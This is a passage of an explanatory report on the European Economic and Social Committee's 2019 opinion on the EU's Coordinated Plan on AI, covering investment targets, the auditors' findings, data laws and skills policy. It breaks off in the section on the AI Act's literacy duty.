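# The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the EU's 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence

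## The 2018 plan and the Committee's opinion on it

The Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence is a programme of joint action that the European Commission, the EU's executive, drew up with the member states and published on 7 December 2018 as COM(2018) 795. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, or the Committee), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other parts of civil society, responded on 15 May 2019 with a nine-page opinion, INT/877. Neither document is a law. The Committee welcomed the plan and called for it to be carried out quickly. It also argued that Europe should pursue competitiveness in artificial intelligence (AI) and public trust in it together.

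### The Committee and its opinions

Under Article 300(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Committee's members represent employers' organisations, workers' organisations and other parts of civil society, notably in socioeconomic, civic, professional and cultural areas. They sit in three matching groups: Employers (Group I), Workers (Group II) and Civil Society Organisations (Group III).

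The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, appoints the Committee's members for five years. For the term from September 2015 to September 2020, it acted on proposals from each member state after consulting the Commission, according to the Council's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/1600* (2015). The Committee had 350 seats in that term (Council of the EU, 2015). Larger countries have more seats. The Council's *Decision 2015/1157* (2015) gave 24 each to Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, nine to Finland and five to Malta.

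Article 304 of the same treaty governs the Committee's opinions. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission must consult the Committee where the treaties require it, and may do so whenever they think it appropriate. The Committee can also issue opinions on its own initiative. An institution may set a deadline of at least a month, and once it passes, the institution can go ahead without the opinion. The Commission did not have to request INT/877, and the Committee classes the opinion as "Optional" on its web page *Coordinated Plan on the development of Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2019).

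The Committee's opinions are not binding, so the institution that requests one may follow all, part or none of it. The Commission does reply to opinions in writing. For example, in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a response to a Committee opinion of October 2024, the Commission says that it shares the Committee's view on the risks of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks) and takes "due account" of a remark on the speed of AI development. Such a reply is evidence that officials read the opinion, but only weak evidence that they changed policy because of it.

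Jukka Ahtela, a Finnish employers' representative on the Committee, suggested in the Confederation of Finnish Industries' *Kylä-Harakka and Ahtela new EK representatives in the European Economic and Social Committee* (2015) that drafting may be more fruitful than the finished statements, because members learn what other interest groups want. He called the Committee part of "proactive and long-term lobbying". If that is right, comparing an opinion's text with later EU policy will miss some of the Committee's influence. The comparison will also include requests that many other bodies were making at the time.

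### The plan

The plan grew out of the European Commission's April 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which had three pillars: more public and private investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission also proposed in the strategy to draw up a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of the year. All member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, launched in April at an event called Digital Day. In its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Commission reasoned that national and EU spending would achieve more if governments aligned their efforts and exchanged good practice.

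On 18 June 2018, the Committee held a stakeholders' summit on AI in Brussels, where Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for the digital economy, announced that coordination with the member states would begin (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches coordinated action plan for artificial intelligence*, 2018). The European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, endorsed the idea of a plan later that month.

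Between June and November 2018, the Commission met several times with the member states, Norway and Switzerland to write the plan. Ministers also discussed it in the Competitiveness Council, the formation of the Council that deals with industry and research. The participants gave priority to fields of public interest, including healthcare, transport, security and energy, and to industries such as manufacturing and finance. In its account of these meetings, the Commission mentions no trade unions, employers' federations or consumer groups. This lends some support to the Committee's later request, in paragraph 1.9 of the opinion, that civil society and the social partners (the employers' organisations and trade unions that negotiate with each other) take part in preparing AI policy.

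The plan is the annex to a communication, a document in which the Commission sets out policy without creating legal obligations. The Commission therefore "invites" the European Council to endorse the plan and the member states to implement it, which includes writing national AI strategies by mid-2019. A government that did nothing faced no penalty. The Commission also invites the Parliament and the Council to adopt the legislation still pending, including the proposals for the next EU budget. It planned for the actions to start in 2019 and 2020 and promised to review and update the plan every year.

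The Committee sums the plan up as joint action in four areas, and answers them in three thematic parts of its opinion.

| Area of the plan | Examples of what the Commission and the states intended | Where the Committee responds |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Public and private spending that would rise to EUR 20 billion a year; a research partnership with industry; large test sites | Part 3, apart from paragraphs 3.10 to 3.12 |
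| Data | Common European data spaces in fields such as manufacturing and energy; a shared database of anonymous health images | Paragraphs 3.10 to 3.12 |
| Skills | Digital skills in all curricula; lifelong learning; support for master's degrees and doctorates in AI | Part 4 |
| Trust | Ethics guidelines from an expert group; a review of safety and liability rules | Part 5 |

The fourfold division omits the communication's heading on security, under which the Commission restates the EU's position that humans must keep control over decisions to use lethal force. The Committee asks for better cybersecurity but does not discuss weapons.

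### From the Bureau's decision to the Official Journal

On 16 October 2018, the Committee's Bureau, a smaller group of members that prepares the plenary sessions, decided to draw up the opinion. This was more than seven weeks before the Commission published the plan, but the Commission had said in April that a plan would come by the end of the year. Also on 16 October, the Bureau decided to draw up an opinion on a forthcoming communication about the single market.

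The Commission did not formally refer the plan to the Committee until 18 February 2019. The ministers adopted their own conclusions on it the same day, stressing investment, excellence in AI technologies and closer research ties between industry and universities, according to the Council of the EU's *European Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council had therefore settled its position before the Committee could offer formal advice.

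The Committee's section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption, the group of members responsible for the file, adopted the text on 2 April 2019. The full Committee adopted it on 15 May, at its 543rd plenary session, with 210 votes for, two against and one abstention. These details are listed at the top of the opinion, the EESC's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The opinion appeared in the EU's Official Journal two months later. The Polish edition, the EESC's *Skoordynowany plan w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji* (2019), is dated 16 July 2019 and has the reference C 240, page 51.

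By July the mid-2019 date for national AI strategies had passed, which affected how useful some of the Committee's advice could be. In paragraph 4.7, for instance, the Committee asks for investment in education and training to be a central part of those strategies. A government that meant to finish on time had about six weeks after the plenary vote to act on this request, and would have done most of its drafting by then. The advice could still help governments that were running late, or those revising their strategies later.

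The majority was overwhelming, but near-unanimity was not unusual for the Committee. On the same day its members passed the EESC's *Single Market Communication* (2019) by 153 votes to one, with one abstention. Two years later they adopted a separate opinion on the Commission's revised AI plan, the EESC's *AI* (2021), by 235 votes to none, with seven abstentions. (That later text has the reference INT/939 and is easy to confuse with INT/877.)

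Members can also disagree sharply over AI. When the Committee later took up "pro-worker AI", the Employers' Group voted against the opinion and tabled a counter-opinion, arguing that the EU should make use of AI at work within its existing legal framework. The counter-opinion received 112 votes in favour and 136 against, with 11 abstentions, which was enough for the Committee to append it to the main text, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*. No counter-opinion accompanies INT/877. One likely reason is that the Committee kept to general requests in 2019. It asked for compliance with labour and consumer law and for a review of existing rules, but did not propose a new law that employers or unions would have had to accept or oppose.

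The rapporteur, the member who prepares the draft, was Tellervo Kylä-Harakka-Ruonala of Finland. She had joined the Employers' Group in autumn 2015 and worked at the Confederation of Finnish Industries, where she was in charge of advocacy on energy, infrastructure and the environment. She trained in environmental science and also worked in Finland's environmental administration. In the Nessling Foundation's interview *Meet the Board*, she describes her dissertation on mathematical models of how industry affects aquatic organisms. She came to AI late, and mentions having taken some open online courses on it.

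The Committee suggests, in paragraphs 1.10 and 2.8, that the EU take sustainable development as its guiding approach to AI, weighing economic, social and environmental aims together. This is a little surprising in a text about AI and competitiveness, but Kylä-Harakka-Ruonala's background may explain it. She argues in the interview that good conditions for companies, people's well-being and a better environment are compatible goals. In 2015 she told the Confederation of Finnish Industries that sustainable development should have a strong presence in the positions of the Employers' Group. However, a rapporteur's draft becomes the Committee's view only after other members have debated it and voted on it.

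### Layout and central claim

The opinion has five numbered parts. The first gives the conclusions and recommendations in ten short paragraphs, and the second makes general comments on the plan. The other three cover innovation and business, preparing people for the future, and trust in AI. The Committee discusses data policy under business development rather than in a separate part. It treats data as something firms need, with data protection and privacy as conditions on its use.

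Most of the requests are addressed to the EU in general, the member states or "policy-makers". The EESC gives the Commission a specific task by name only twice. In paragraph 3.13 it invites the Commission to work with industry and other stakeholders to identify rules that might hinder trustworthy AI, the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. In paragraph 5.7 it calls on the Commission to finish evaluating existing legislation in fields such as safety and liability. These requests are easier to check against later events than a general call for a favourable business environment.

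The Committee's central claim, in paragraph 1.1, is that to succeed in global competition the EU must lead in innovation and investment while keeping AI trustworthy and following the principle of "human in command". Under this principle, people keep control of AI systems and decide whether, when and how to use them. In paragraph 2.7, the Committee adds that the EU should go its own way with determination and that policy-makers should consider competitiveness and trust together. It argues that trustworthiness "has the potential to become a competitive edge for the EU", but that the other components of competitiveness must also be in place.

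The Committee does not always lead with this claim. In its catalogue of opinions, it introduces INT/877 with the sentence from paragraph 1.1, but the seven key points on its web page cover inclusiveness, funding, the business environment, data, education, support for workers and sustainable development, and do not mention trustworthiness or "human in command".

The Committee links trust to Europe's competitiveness in paragraph 5.1, where it writes that consumers, employees, employers, entrepreneurs and investors all expect trustworthiness. On this account, people who trust AI will use it and invest in it, so a region that has earned their trust will see faster uptake. The Commission reasoned similarly in the plan, where it called trust necessary for societies to accept and use AI. The Committee offers no data for the argument, and its four footnotes cite its own earlier opinions and the plan's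 annex.

The argument is plausible for uptake but weaker for competition with firms from outside Europe. If American or Chinese companies can build systems that Europeans trust equally well, trustworthiness becomes a condition of selling in Europe and gives European firms no lead. They would gain an edge only if they could meet the standard more cheaply than their rivals, or if buyers outside Europe came to prefer it. The Committee's wording is consistent with this doubt, since it calls the edge only "potential".

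In paragraph 3.13, the Committee wants a framework that stimulates innovation and avoids "overly detailed rules and requirements", while ensuring that AI is trustworthy. A detailed rule may be what makes a system trustworthy to the people its decisions affect, yet be too expensive for a small firm to follow. The Committee gives no method for deciding what to do when the two aims conflict in this way.

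## Coordinating national strategies and investment

In the plan, coordination means that the Commission and the member states agree on common aims, act on them separately and then compare results. The plan's annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), sets out the arrangements. The Commission wanted national AI strategies by mid-2019 that set out how much each government would invest and how it would proceed. A government could instead add AI to a broader programme, and it could decide the form, contents and management of its own strategy.

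A committee of national officials, the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and Artificial Intelligence, would steer the discussions. It would meet at least twice a year and keep ministries in touch with industry, academia and civil society. The states and the Commission committed to monitoring progress annually. To do this, they planned to agree during 2019 on how to measure investment and on comparable benchmarks for AI uptake. AI Watch, a monitoring service of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would help with the analysis.

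The plan does not make coordination binding. It sets no enforceable duty for each member state to make a defined contribution, such as a share of an investment target or a yearly report in a fixed format. Even the EU's own contributions from 2020 onwards were provisional, because they depended on budgets and programmes that the EU had not yet adopted.

### The Committee's case for acting together

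In paragraph 2.4, the EESC says that both the EU and the member states need to plan measures because their competences vary by policy area. Member states run their own schools, for example, while the EU makes many of the rules of the single market. The Committee adds that coordination produces better results for the EU as a whole. It urges all states to take "the necessary steps towards the common objectives", while recognising that conditions differ from country to country.

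In paragraph 2.5, the EESC extends its call for cooperation beyond governments to "all actors of society", which it considers necessary to avoid inconsistencies, overlaps and gaps. In paragraph 2.6, it calls for speed because AI is progressing fast outside the EU, but it also wants governments to keep their long-term goals.

The division of powers is a good reason for both the EU and its member states to act, but it does not settle how firmly they should commit to each other. A government could accept all of paragraph 2.4 and still spend nothing extra, citing its different conditions, because the Committee does not say which steps are necessary or what a small state should contribute.

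The point about overlaps applies more strongly to infrastructure than to research. Two research groups working on the same problem may waste money, but they may also check each other's results. In the plan, the European Commission argued against duplicate infrastructure when it proposed spending up to EUR 1.5 billion on a few large test sites open to users from across Europe.

### The EUR 20 billion targets

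The plan set two targets for combined public and private investment. The first was a total of at least EUR 20 billion from 2018 to 2020. The second was a gradual increase to EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade.

The Commission put the public share of the yearly investment at EUR 7 billion. It proposed that at least EUR 1 billion of this come from Horizon Europe, which funds research and innovation, and Digital Europe, which helps organisations use digital technology.

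| Source of the money | EUR billion a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| EU programmes | at least 1 | 5% |
| Member states | about 6 | 30% |
| Firms and other private investors | about 13 | 65% |

The EU budget would therefore supply only about a twentieth of the total. The Commission relied on governments and companies for the rest, and it did not divide the EUR 6 billion among the states. According to a McKinsey estimate that the Commission cites, private investors put between EUR 2.4 billion and EUR 3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with EUR 12.1 billion to EUR 18.6 billion in North America. To reach EUR 13 billion, private investors in Europe would have to invest four to five times as much as in 2016.

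### The Committee's requests on funding

In paragraph 3.4 the Committee supports more funding for AI and names four EU instruments it considers necessary: Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, InvestEU and the European Fund for Strategic Investments. The last two use EU guarantees to encourage lending and investment. The Committee argues in paragraph 3.5 that most of the money still has to come from the private sector, and that public funding is essential because it "provides leverage for private investment".

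Leverage here means that a public grant, loan or guarantee covers part of the risk, so that an investor who would otherwise have stayed out takes part. The Commission already had two partnerships with industry, on robotics and big data, which combined EUR 1.2 billion of public money with EUR 3.2 billion from companies. That is about 2.7 private euros for each public one, compared with the 1.9 or so that the yearly target requires.

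Such ratios are not proof that the public money caused the private spending, since some firms would have invested anyway. The Committee does not discuss this problem, but two of its other requests in paragraph 3.5 are relevant to it. It asks for "more user-friendly" funding practices, which matter most to small firms without staff to handle applications. It also asks for funding rules that encourage risk-taking, and public money is more likely to make a difference in projects that a bank would turn down.

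The Committee also asks for easier connections between small firms and the networks that the Commission was planning, which included research centres, testing facilities and Digital Innovation Hubs. The hubs are local centres where firms and public bodies can get technology, testing, training and advice. The Committee says civil society organisations and the social partners should take part in their work (paragraph 3.6). It calls for more investment in high-performance computers and 5G mobile networks, and for the EU to be among the leaders in quantum technology (paragraph 3.9). It also notes that taxation and regulation affect firms' investment decisions (paragraph 3.3).

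The Committee names no sum, national share or indicator of its own in the opinion. It neither repeats nor questions the EUR 20 billion targets. An advisory body can reasonably leave budgets to others, but almost any increase in spending would satisfy a request for "more funding".

### The 2021 opinion

The Commission revised the plan in April 2021, and the EESC responded that September with INT/939, criticising the weakness of the arrangements more directly than before. It cites "the lack of binding coordination" and, to overcome it, asks for continuous monitoring with performance indicators that all stakeholders would help devise (paragraph 1.10). It also wants "a clear definition of individual responsibilities" (paragraph 1.7) and warns that differing national strategies could fragment the EU's effort (paragraph 2.6).

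The Committee proposed milder measures than its description of the problem would suggest. It supported indicators that would show which governments were falling behind, but did not ask for obligations or national spending targets. Some governments might respond to the embarrassment, but others could ignore the comparison.

The Committee was also optimistic about how much other investment EU money would attract. In paragraph 3.2, it expected the EU's EUR 1 billion a year to help raise total investment to EUR 20 billion a year between 2021 and 2027. Governments and firms would have to invest EUR 19 for every euro from the EU, and the Committee did not explain why they would.

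### The auditors' verdict on coordination

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, assessed the Commission's work on AI in its Special Report 08/2024. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the audit covered the coordination of the 2018 and 2021 plans, EU support for companies that were deploying and expanding AI, and EU-funded AI research from 2014 to 2022. It covered regulation up to the end of 2023. The audit therefore came too early to judge the newest programmes.

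The European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission's coordination with the member states had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary governance tools and information. There was no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. It was also unclear how the states would contribute to the EU's targets, which the Commission had not changed since 2018 and which the auditors called vague and outdated.

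The auditors found that the Commission had generally managed to increase EU spending on AI research but had not significantly boosted private co-financing. In its replies, the European Commission (2024) explained that the EU pays the full cost of most of the AI research projects it supports because much of the technology is still far from the market. This is a reasonable defence of the research funding, but it fits poorly with the argument that public money draws in private investment, because a fully funded project does not require any company to contribute. The Commission maintained that the indirect effect on industry was much larger, but conceded that it could not fully track co-financing through its funding programmes.

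The European Innovation Council, an EU scheme that gives grants and equity to risky young companies, was a better example. Each euro of EU investment had brought in an average of EUR 3.5 of private co-investment. The scheme's equity fund had a difficult start, with low payments in 2022. The auditors also found that the EU's AI plans had so far led to only modest capital support for innovators. The Commission described European capital markets as less mature and more averse to risk than their leading rivals, which supports the Committee's 2019 request for rules that encourage risk-taking.

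The auditors and the Commission also gave different impressions of whether the EU had delivered its own share. The auditors found that it had underspent on AI by EUR 600 million because Horizon Europe started late in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The Commission counted more than EUR 3 billion for AI in the 2021 and 2022 calls for proposals, well above EUR 1 billion a year. These figures need not conflict, since calls for proposals come before the spending.

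The auditors made several recommendations on targets and monitoring. The Commission rejected three of them, and the Council largely agreed with the Commission when it discussed the report in November 2024.

| Recommendation | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the investment targets by mid-2025 | Accepted | Agreed that the 2018 targets no longer work as a benchmark, and called for a revised plan |
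| Agree on national investment targets | Rejected | Warned that prescriptive national targets could distort investment |
| Monitor the plan's progress regularly | Accepted | Welcomed the Commission's work on a new monitoring framework |
| Tag AI spending across the whole EU budget | Rejected | Preferred more effort on exploiting research results |
| Set AI-specific performance indicators | Rejected | Agreed that measurable indicators are needed, and asked the Commission to review whether they should be specific to AI |

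The Commission's main argument against national targets was that governments might all put their money into popular areas such as generative AI and neglect others. The Committee had a similar concern about overlaps and gaps, but the Commission used it to argue against firmer commitments. The argument is not very strong, because a spending target sets only the amount a state invests. Governments could agree on national amounts and still pool part of the money for supercomputers. The ministers in the Council also had an interest in the outcome, because their own governments would have had to meet the targets.

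The objection to tagging and indicators is stronger, because both would mean extra reporting for the firms and public bodies that receive EU money. The agreement behind the 2021–2027 budget requires the EU to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, but not on AI. The detailed monitoring the Committee wanted in 2021 would also make it harder to provide the simpler funding it wanted in 2019.

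### What the member states did

The auditors concentrated on the Commission, while *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the national governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares its members' economic policies, carried out this review with the Commission. All 27 member states answered a survey between July and October 2024, and 23 took part in interviews. The OECD supplemented the answers with desk research and had the national authorities validate the notes on their countries. Governments were therefore describing their own performance, some in much less depth than others.

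When the Commission published the plan in 2018, four of today's 27 EU members had a dedicated AI strategy (Finland, France, Germany and Sweden), as did the United Kingdom, then still a member. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 had adopted a national strategy and the other three were preparing one. The Commission has presented this increase as a success for voluntary coordination, but its own list from 2018 shows that another twelve of today's members were already developing strategies, so some of them would probably have finished without the plan.

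Voluntary coordination achieved less on budgets. Only 12 of the 27 states had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The others paid for AI through individual ministries or wider digital programmes, which makes it hard to separate from other spending. In 2018 the Commission had expected the strategies to outline investment levels. Without those figures, it is hard to add up what the states contribute towards their EUR 6 billion a year.

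Most governments told the OECD that they had considered the plan when they wrote their strategies, but domestic priorities still largely determined what they did. They also wanted more practical guidance on how to reach the plan's goals. The OECD found little structured cooperation across borders, except in fields such as cloud computing, high-performance computing and genomic data, where a country gains a great deal from sharing equipment or data with others. Governments may therefore coordinate most readily where it saves them money or gives them something they could not build alone.

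Monitoring varied just as much. More than half of the states said they had evaluated their strategies, but few had published the results or brought in outside evaluators. The OECD suggests common indicators at EU level. The Committee had asked for indicators in 2021, and the states and the Commission had meant to agree on benchmarks in 2019.

### Has the EU met the targets?

Whether the EU met its investment targets depends on what counts as investment in AI. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated in *AI Watch* that the EU invested between EUR 12.7 billion and EUR 16 billion in 2020, or 64% to 80% of the yearly target. About two thirds of it was private, close to the split the Commission had in mind. Their figures and growth rates imply a total of roughly EUR 31 billion to EUR 37 billion for 2018 to 2020, well above the first target of EUR 20 billion.

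The estimates vary, however. The growth rates given by Evas and colleagues imply about EUR 10.6 billion to EUR 12.5 billion for 2019. An earlier edition in the same series, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, estimates EUR 7.9 billion to EUR 9 billion for that year, and the Committee's 2021 opinion cites EUR 7 billion.

Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) give a newer and much higher estimate in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*. They put the EU's AI investment in 2023 at EUR 257 billion, within a range of EUR 220 billion to EUR 294 billion, and attribute 73% of it to the private sector. On this estimate, investment was almost thirteen times the yearly target, and the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes the target as "largely met".

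Fonteneau and colleagues start from economy-wide spending on items such as software, computer hardware, research and the pay of IT specialists. They multiply each item by a coefficient, the share they attribute to AI based on patents, university courses and workforce statistics. If firms spend EUR 100 billion on software and the coefficient is 5%, for example, EUR 5 billion counts as AI investment. Doubling the coefficient would double the result. The definition of AI investment is also very broad, and includes brand building and product design. Skills make up 41% of the total, and research and development only 13%.

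Evas and colleagues used the same two steps for 2020. Both estimates can be right only if investment grew at least thirteenfold in three years. AI spending rose quickly in this period, but differences in the coefficients and categories probably explain much of the gap. Fonteneau and colleagues present their results as broad estimates.

Venture capital investment in AI, however, was almost EUR 7 billion in the EU and EUR 58.5 billion in the United States, according to Commission data reported by Euronews (2025). Venture capital is only one kind of investment, so these figures do not mean that the EU missed its target. They do show that the EU can pass EUR 20 billion a year and still be far behind its main competitor, which was the concern that led the Commission to set a target.

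### Larger sums since 2025

In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise EUR 200 billion in public and private money for AI in Europe (AFP, *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment*, Fortune, 2025). Companies and investors had pledged EUR 150 billion, and the EU would add EUR 50 billion. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes this as ten times the ambition of 2018. That overstates the increase, because it compares a total with the 2018 figure of EUR 20 billion a year, which over ten years also comes to EUR 200 billion.

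InvestAI still does not specify what each member state should contribute. Von der Leyen divided the sum between private investors and the EU, and she did not present it as the reassessment of the plan's targets that the Commission had promised the auditors by mid-2025. In October 2025 the OECD was still using EUR 20 billion a year as the plan's target.

Some of the funding presented as new may not be new. In April 2026 the Commission highlighted EUR 1 billion in funding calls for the uptake of AI, mostly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The think tank Open Future pointed out in *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) that the Commission had already proposed at least this much per year from the same two programmes in 2018. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reported in *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* that the structure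 of the EU's EUR 50 billion part of InvestAI was still under discussion and that it had raised no private capital. In June 2026 Open Future noted in *From frameworks to factories* that the Commission's plans for "tech sovereignty" included a further EUR 100 billion.

The EU has made more progress on the Committee's request for computing capacity. By April 2026 it had 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The Commission was already building up shared supercomputing when the Committee wrote its opinion, so the request supported an existing policy.

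Outsiders still have difficulty checking the larger totals. Warso and Keseru found AI money spread across budget lines, loans and partnerships with different disclosure rules and definitions of AI. They identify the lack of a consistent EU-wide method for tagging AI spending as a major obstacle. The auditors recommended such a method in 2024, but the Commission rejected the recommendation.

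## Access to data and skills for a changing labour market

Investment does little for a firm that lacks the data to train an AI system or the staff to use one. The EESC therefore asks for better access to data and more training, and considers how the EU should help people whose jobs disappear. Its requests on data were close to what the Commission already planned, but the Committee later split over AI's effect on work.

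### Five properties of useful data

In paragraph 3.10, the EESC lists five properties that data should have but does not define them. A data set can have some of these properties and lack others, as in the example of hospital scans.

| Property | Meaning | How hospital scans could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The data are accurate, complete and representative enough for the task | Many labels are wrong, or nearly all the patients are elderly men |
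| Availability | The data exist and the holder is willing to supply them | The hospital deletes old scans or keeps them to itself |
| Accessibility | A user can obtain the data in practice | A researcher has to request every scan on paper |
| Interoperability | Data from different sources work together | Two hospitals use incompatible file formats |
| Free ("smooth") flow | Data can move across borders and between organisations | National rules keep the scans inside the country |

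Each property needs its own remedy. A ban on national storage rules helps data to flow, for example, but does nothing about wrong labels.

In paragraph 3.11, the Committee asks for all users to have access to the large data sets that public bodies generate. It also asks for better application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program fetch data from another automatically, as when a route planner collects live bus positions. It wants supportive conditions for European data-sharing platforms and backs the common European data space, a planned set of rules and infrastructure for sharing and reusing data across the EU.

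The European Commission had already included most of this in the plan's annex. It intended to spend up to EUR 100 million on tools for public data, including APIs, and EUR 50 million in 2019 on digital platforms for industry. It proposed up to EUR 1 billion for the data space after 2020. It also promised a support centre that would offer firms model contracts for sharing data.

### The case for European platforms

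The Committee's own contribution is to argue, in paragraph 3.12, that big companies from outside Europe dominate consumer platforms, but that the EU has "significant potential" in platforms that connect businesses with each other or public bodies with citizens.

The Committee does not explain why Europe would do better there, but some reasons are plausible. A consumer platform becomes more attractive with every user who joins, so latecomers struggle to attract users. A platform for machine builders may need only a few hundred firms and a good knowledge of the trade, and European manufacturers already own many of the machines that produce the data. In public services, governments choose the supplier and can set the conditions.

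Manufacturers may, however, refuse to share data with their rivals, and a platform that few firms join is of little use to any of them. Public services differ in language and law, so a platform that works in Estonia may not find users in France. A European platform may also still depend on American companies' servers, because those companies supply most of Europe's cloud computing.

Developments over the following five years only modestly support the Committee's position. The OECD found that a growing number of member states were building shared data environments, and that 15 of the 27 had a national data strategy. But only three reported dedicated initiatives for sharing data on mobility, and data sharing in agriculture remained limited. These findings suggest that governments had done little to supply European platforms with data in two fields where such platforms could be useful, although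 they do not measure the platforms' market share.

The Committee's requests are also in tension with each other. It asks for public data to be open to "all users" and for a level playing field with foreign competitors. Equal access to data may not produce a level playing field, because "all users" includes the foreign companies that already dominate consumer platforms and have the most computing power to exploit the data.

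### Where the limits clash

The Committee wants data to flow "while securing data protection and privacy". It also wants access and reuse to be compatible with fair competition and appropriate protection of intellectual property. The Committee does not say which aim should take priority when they conflict.

In the plan, the Commission proposed a database of anonymised health images donated by patients, at first for the most common cancers. It set aside about EUR 35 million for this project and another on genetic data and rare diseases.

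Privacy can conflict with data quality. A scan is more useful if a researcher also knows the patient's age, treatment and later health, but every added detail makes the patient easier to identify. If the hospital destroys the link between scan and patient, nobody can add the results of later check-ups, although the Commission wanted the images to improve follow-up care. If it keeps the link, the data remain personal and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Patients who donate their scans may also differ from those who do not, so an AI system trained on those scans may work less well for everyone else.

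Protecting intellectual property can conflict with protecting competition. A hospital that has paid specialists to mark tumours on thousands of scans has reason to object if other developers can copy the markings for free. But if the hospital sells exclusive access to one company, other companies may be unable to build a rival product.

### The data laws that followed

The EU has since passed several laws that correspond to the Committee's requests.

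| Law | Main change | Related request |
|---|---|---|
| Open Data Directive (2019) | Public bodies must offer certain "high-value" data sets free of charge, in most cases, and through APIs | Open public data and better interfaces |
| Data Governance Act (2022) | Data-sharing services must stay neutral, and public bodies get rules for the reuse of protected data | European platforms for data sharing |
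| Data Act (2023) | Users of connected products can obtain the data these products generate and pass them to another firm | Availability and flow of industrial data |
| European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) | Researchers and firms can apply to national bodies for access to health data | A common European data space |

Parliament and the Council adopted the Open Data Directive on 20 June 2019, five weeks after the Committee's vote. Their negotiators had agreed on its content in January, so the directive's match with the opinion is not evidence that the Committee influenced it.

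Lawmakers also had to settle some of the conflicts that the Committee left open. Under the Data Act, users cannot pass their product data to the very large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", which puts competition policy ahead of openness. For health data, the EU chose controlled access over open publication. Approved researchers work with the data inside a secure computing environment, and patients can opt out. An opt-out should produce more complete data than donation, but it allows the use of data from patients who have never actively agreed, whereas the 2018 plan relied on their consent. Most of the rules on reusing health data will apply only from March 2029.

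These laws may change again, as the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" in November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and the Data Act, among others. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The OECD found that member states interpret and apply EU legislation on health data differently, which holds back the use of AI in healthcare.

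### Three kinds of skill

The EESC distinguishes specialist "AI skills" from the skills to apply AI in a particular business (paragraph 3.7), and adds basic AI literacy for everyone (paragraph 4.3). In a hospital, for example, an engineer needs specialist skills to build a system that reads scans, a radiologist needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and a patient needs only enough understanding to ask how it was used in a diagnosis.

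The plan concentrated its EU money on the more advanced skills. The Commission proposed EUR 700 million after 2020 for master's degrees, traineeships and short courses in AI, high-performance computing and cybersecurity. In 2018, about two thirds of the member states had fewer than ten master's programmes with a strong focus on AI. The Committee asks the EU and the member states to fund research projects, which it considers the best way to develop new specialists for industry. The Committee does not discuss how to keep these people in Europe, although the Commission named this as a problem in the plan.

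For the wider population, the Committee calls for curriculum reform from primary school to university (paragraph 4.5). It wants a strong base in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but also stresses the social sciences and the arts, because developing and using AI takes "wide competencies". This breadth is sensible for people who will use AI in their jobs. For example, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants needs to understand discrimination at least as well as statistics. The Committee does not say what schools should drop from their already full timetables to make room.

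School reform comes too late for people already working. In paragraph 4.6 the Committee therefore calls lifelong learning a necessity for everyone, including teachers, and expects it to happen increasingly at work and to follow "individual ambitions". But training at work may not match workers' ambitions, because an employer has good reason to teach staff the software it uses and much less reason to prepare a cashier for a career elsewhere. The Committee does not say who should pay for training for a new career or whether workers should get time off for it.

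The Committee says the social partners (unions and employers) should help anticipate changes in work and support digital skills (paragraph 4.2), and should help design and carry out training programmes alongside governments, schools and consumer organisations (paragraph 4.4). Unions and employers often see which tasks are changing before a ministry does, but they mainly represent existing firms and workers and may know less about jobs that do not exist yet.

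By late 2024 governments had made progress on several of these points. The OECD found that more than half of the member states had digital literacy programmes in schools, often with coding or robotics, and that some universities were bringing AI into the humanities and business studies. At least 14 states had national strategies with AI literacy as a main element, and 12 had structured training schemes specifically for AI. It is hard to tell how much people have learned, because the OECD counted programmes and few governments systematically track AI courses and graduates.

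Governments gave less attention to AI specialists and to women. About a quarter of the states had programmes to attract or keep AI researchers and postgraduates, and only one reported helping employers outside academia to recruit AI professionals. The Committee had asked in paragraph 2.10 for special measures to increase women's AI skills. Many governments encourage women to enter science and technology in general, but the OECD found few efforts aimed at AI.

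### The AI literacy duty

The EU has also legislated on AI training for staff. Article 4 of the EU's 2024 AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Providers develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers use them professionally.

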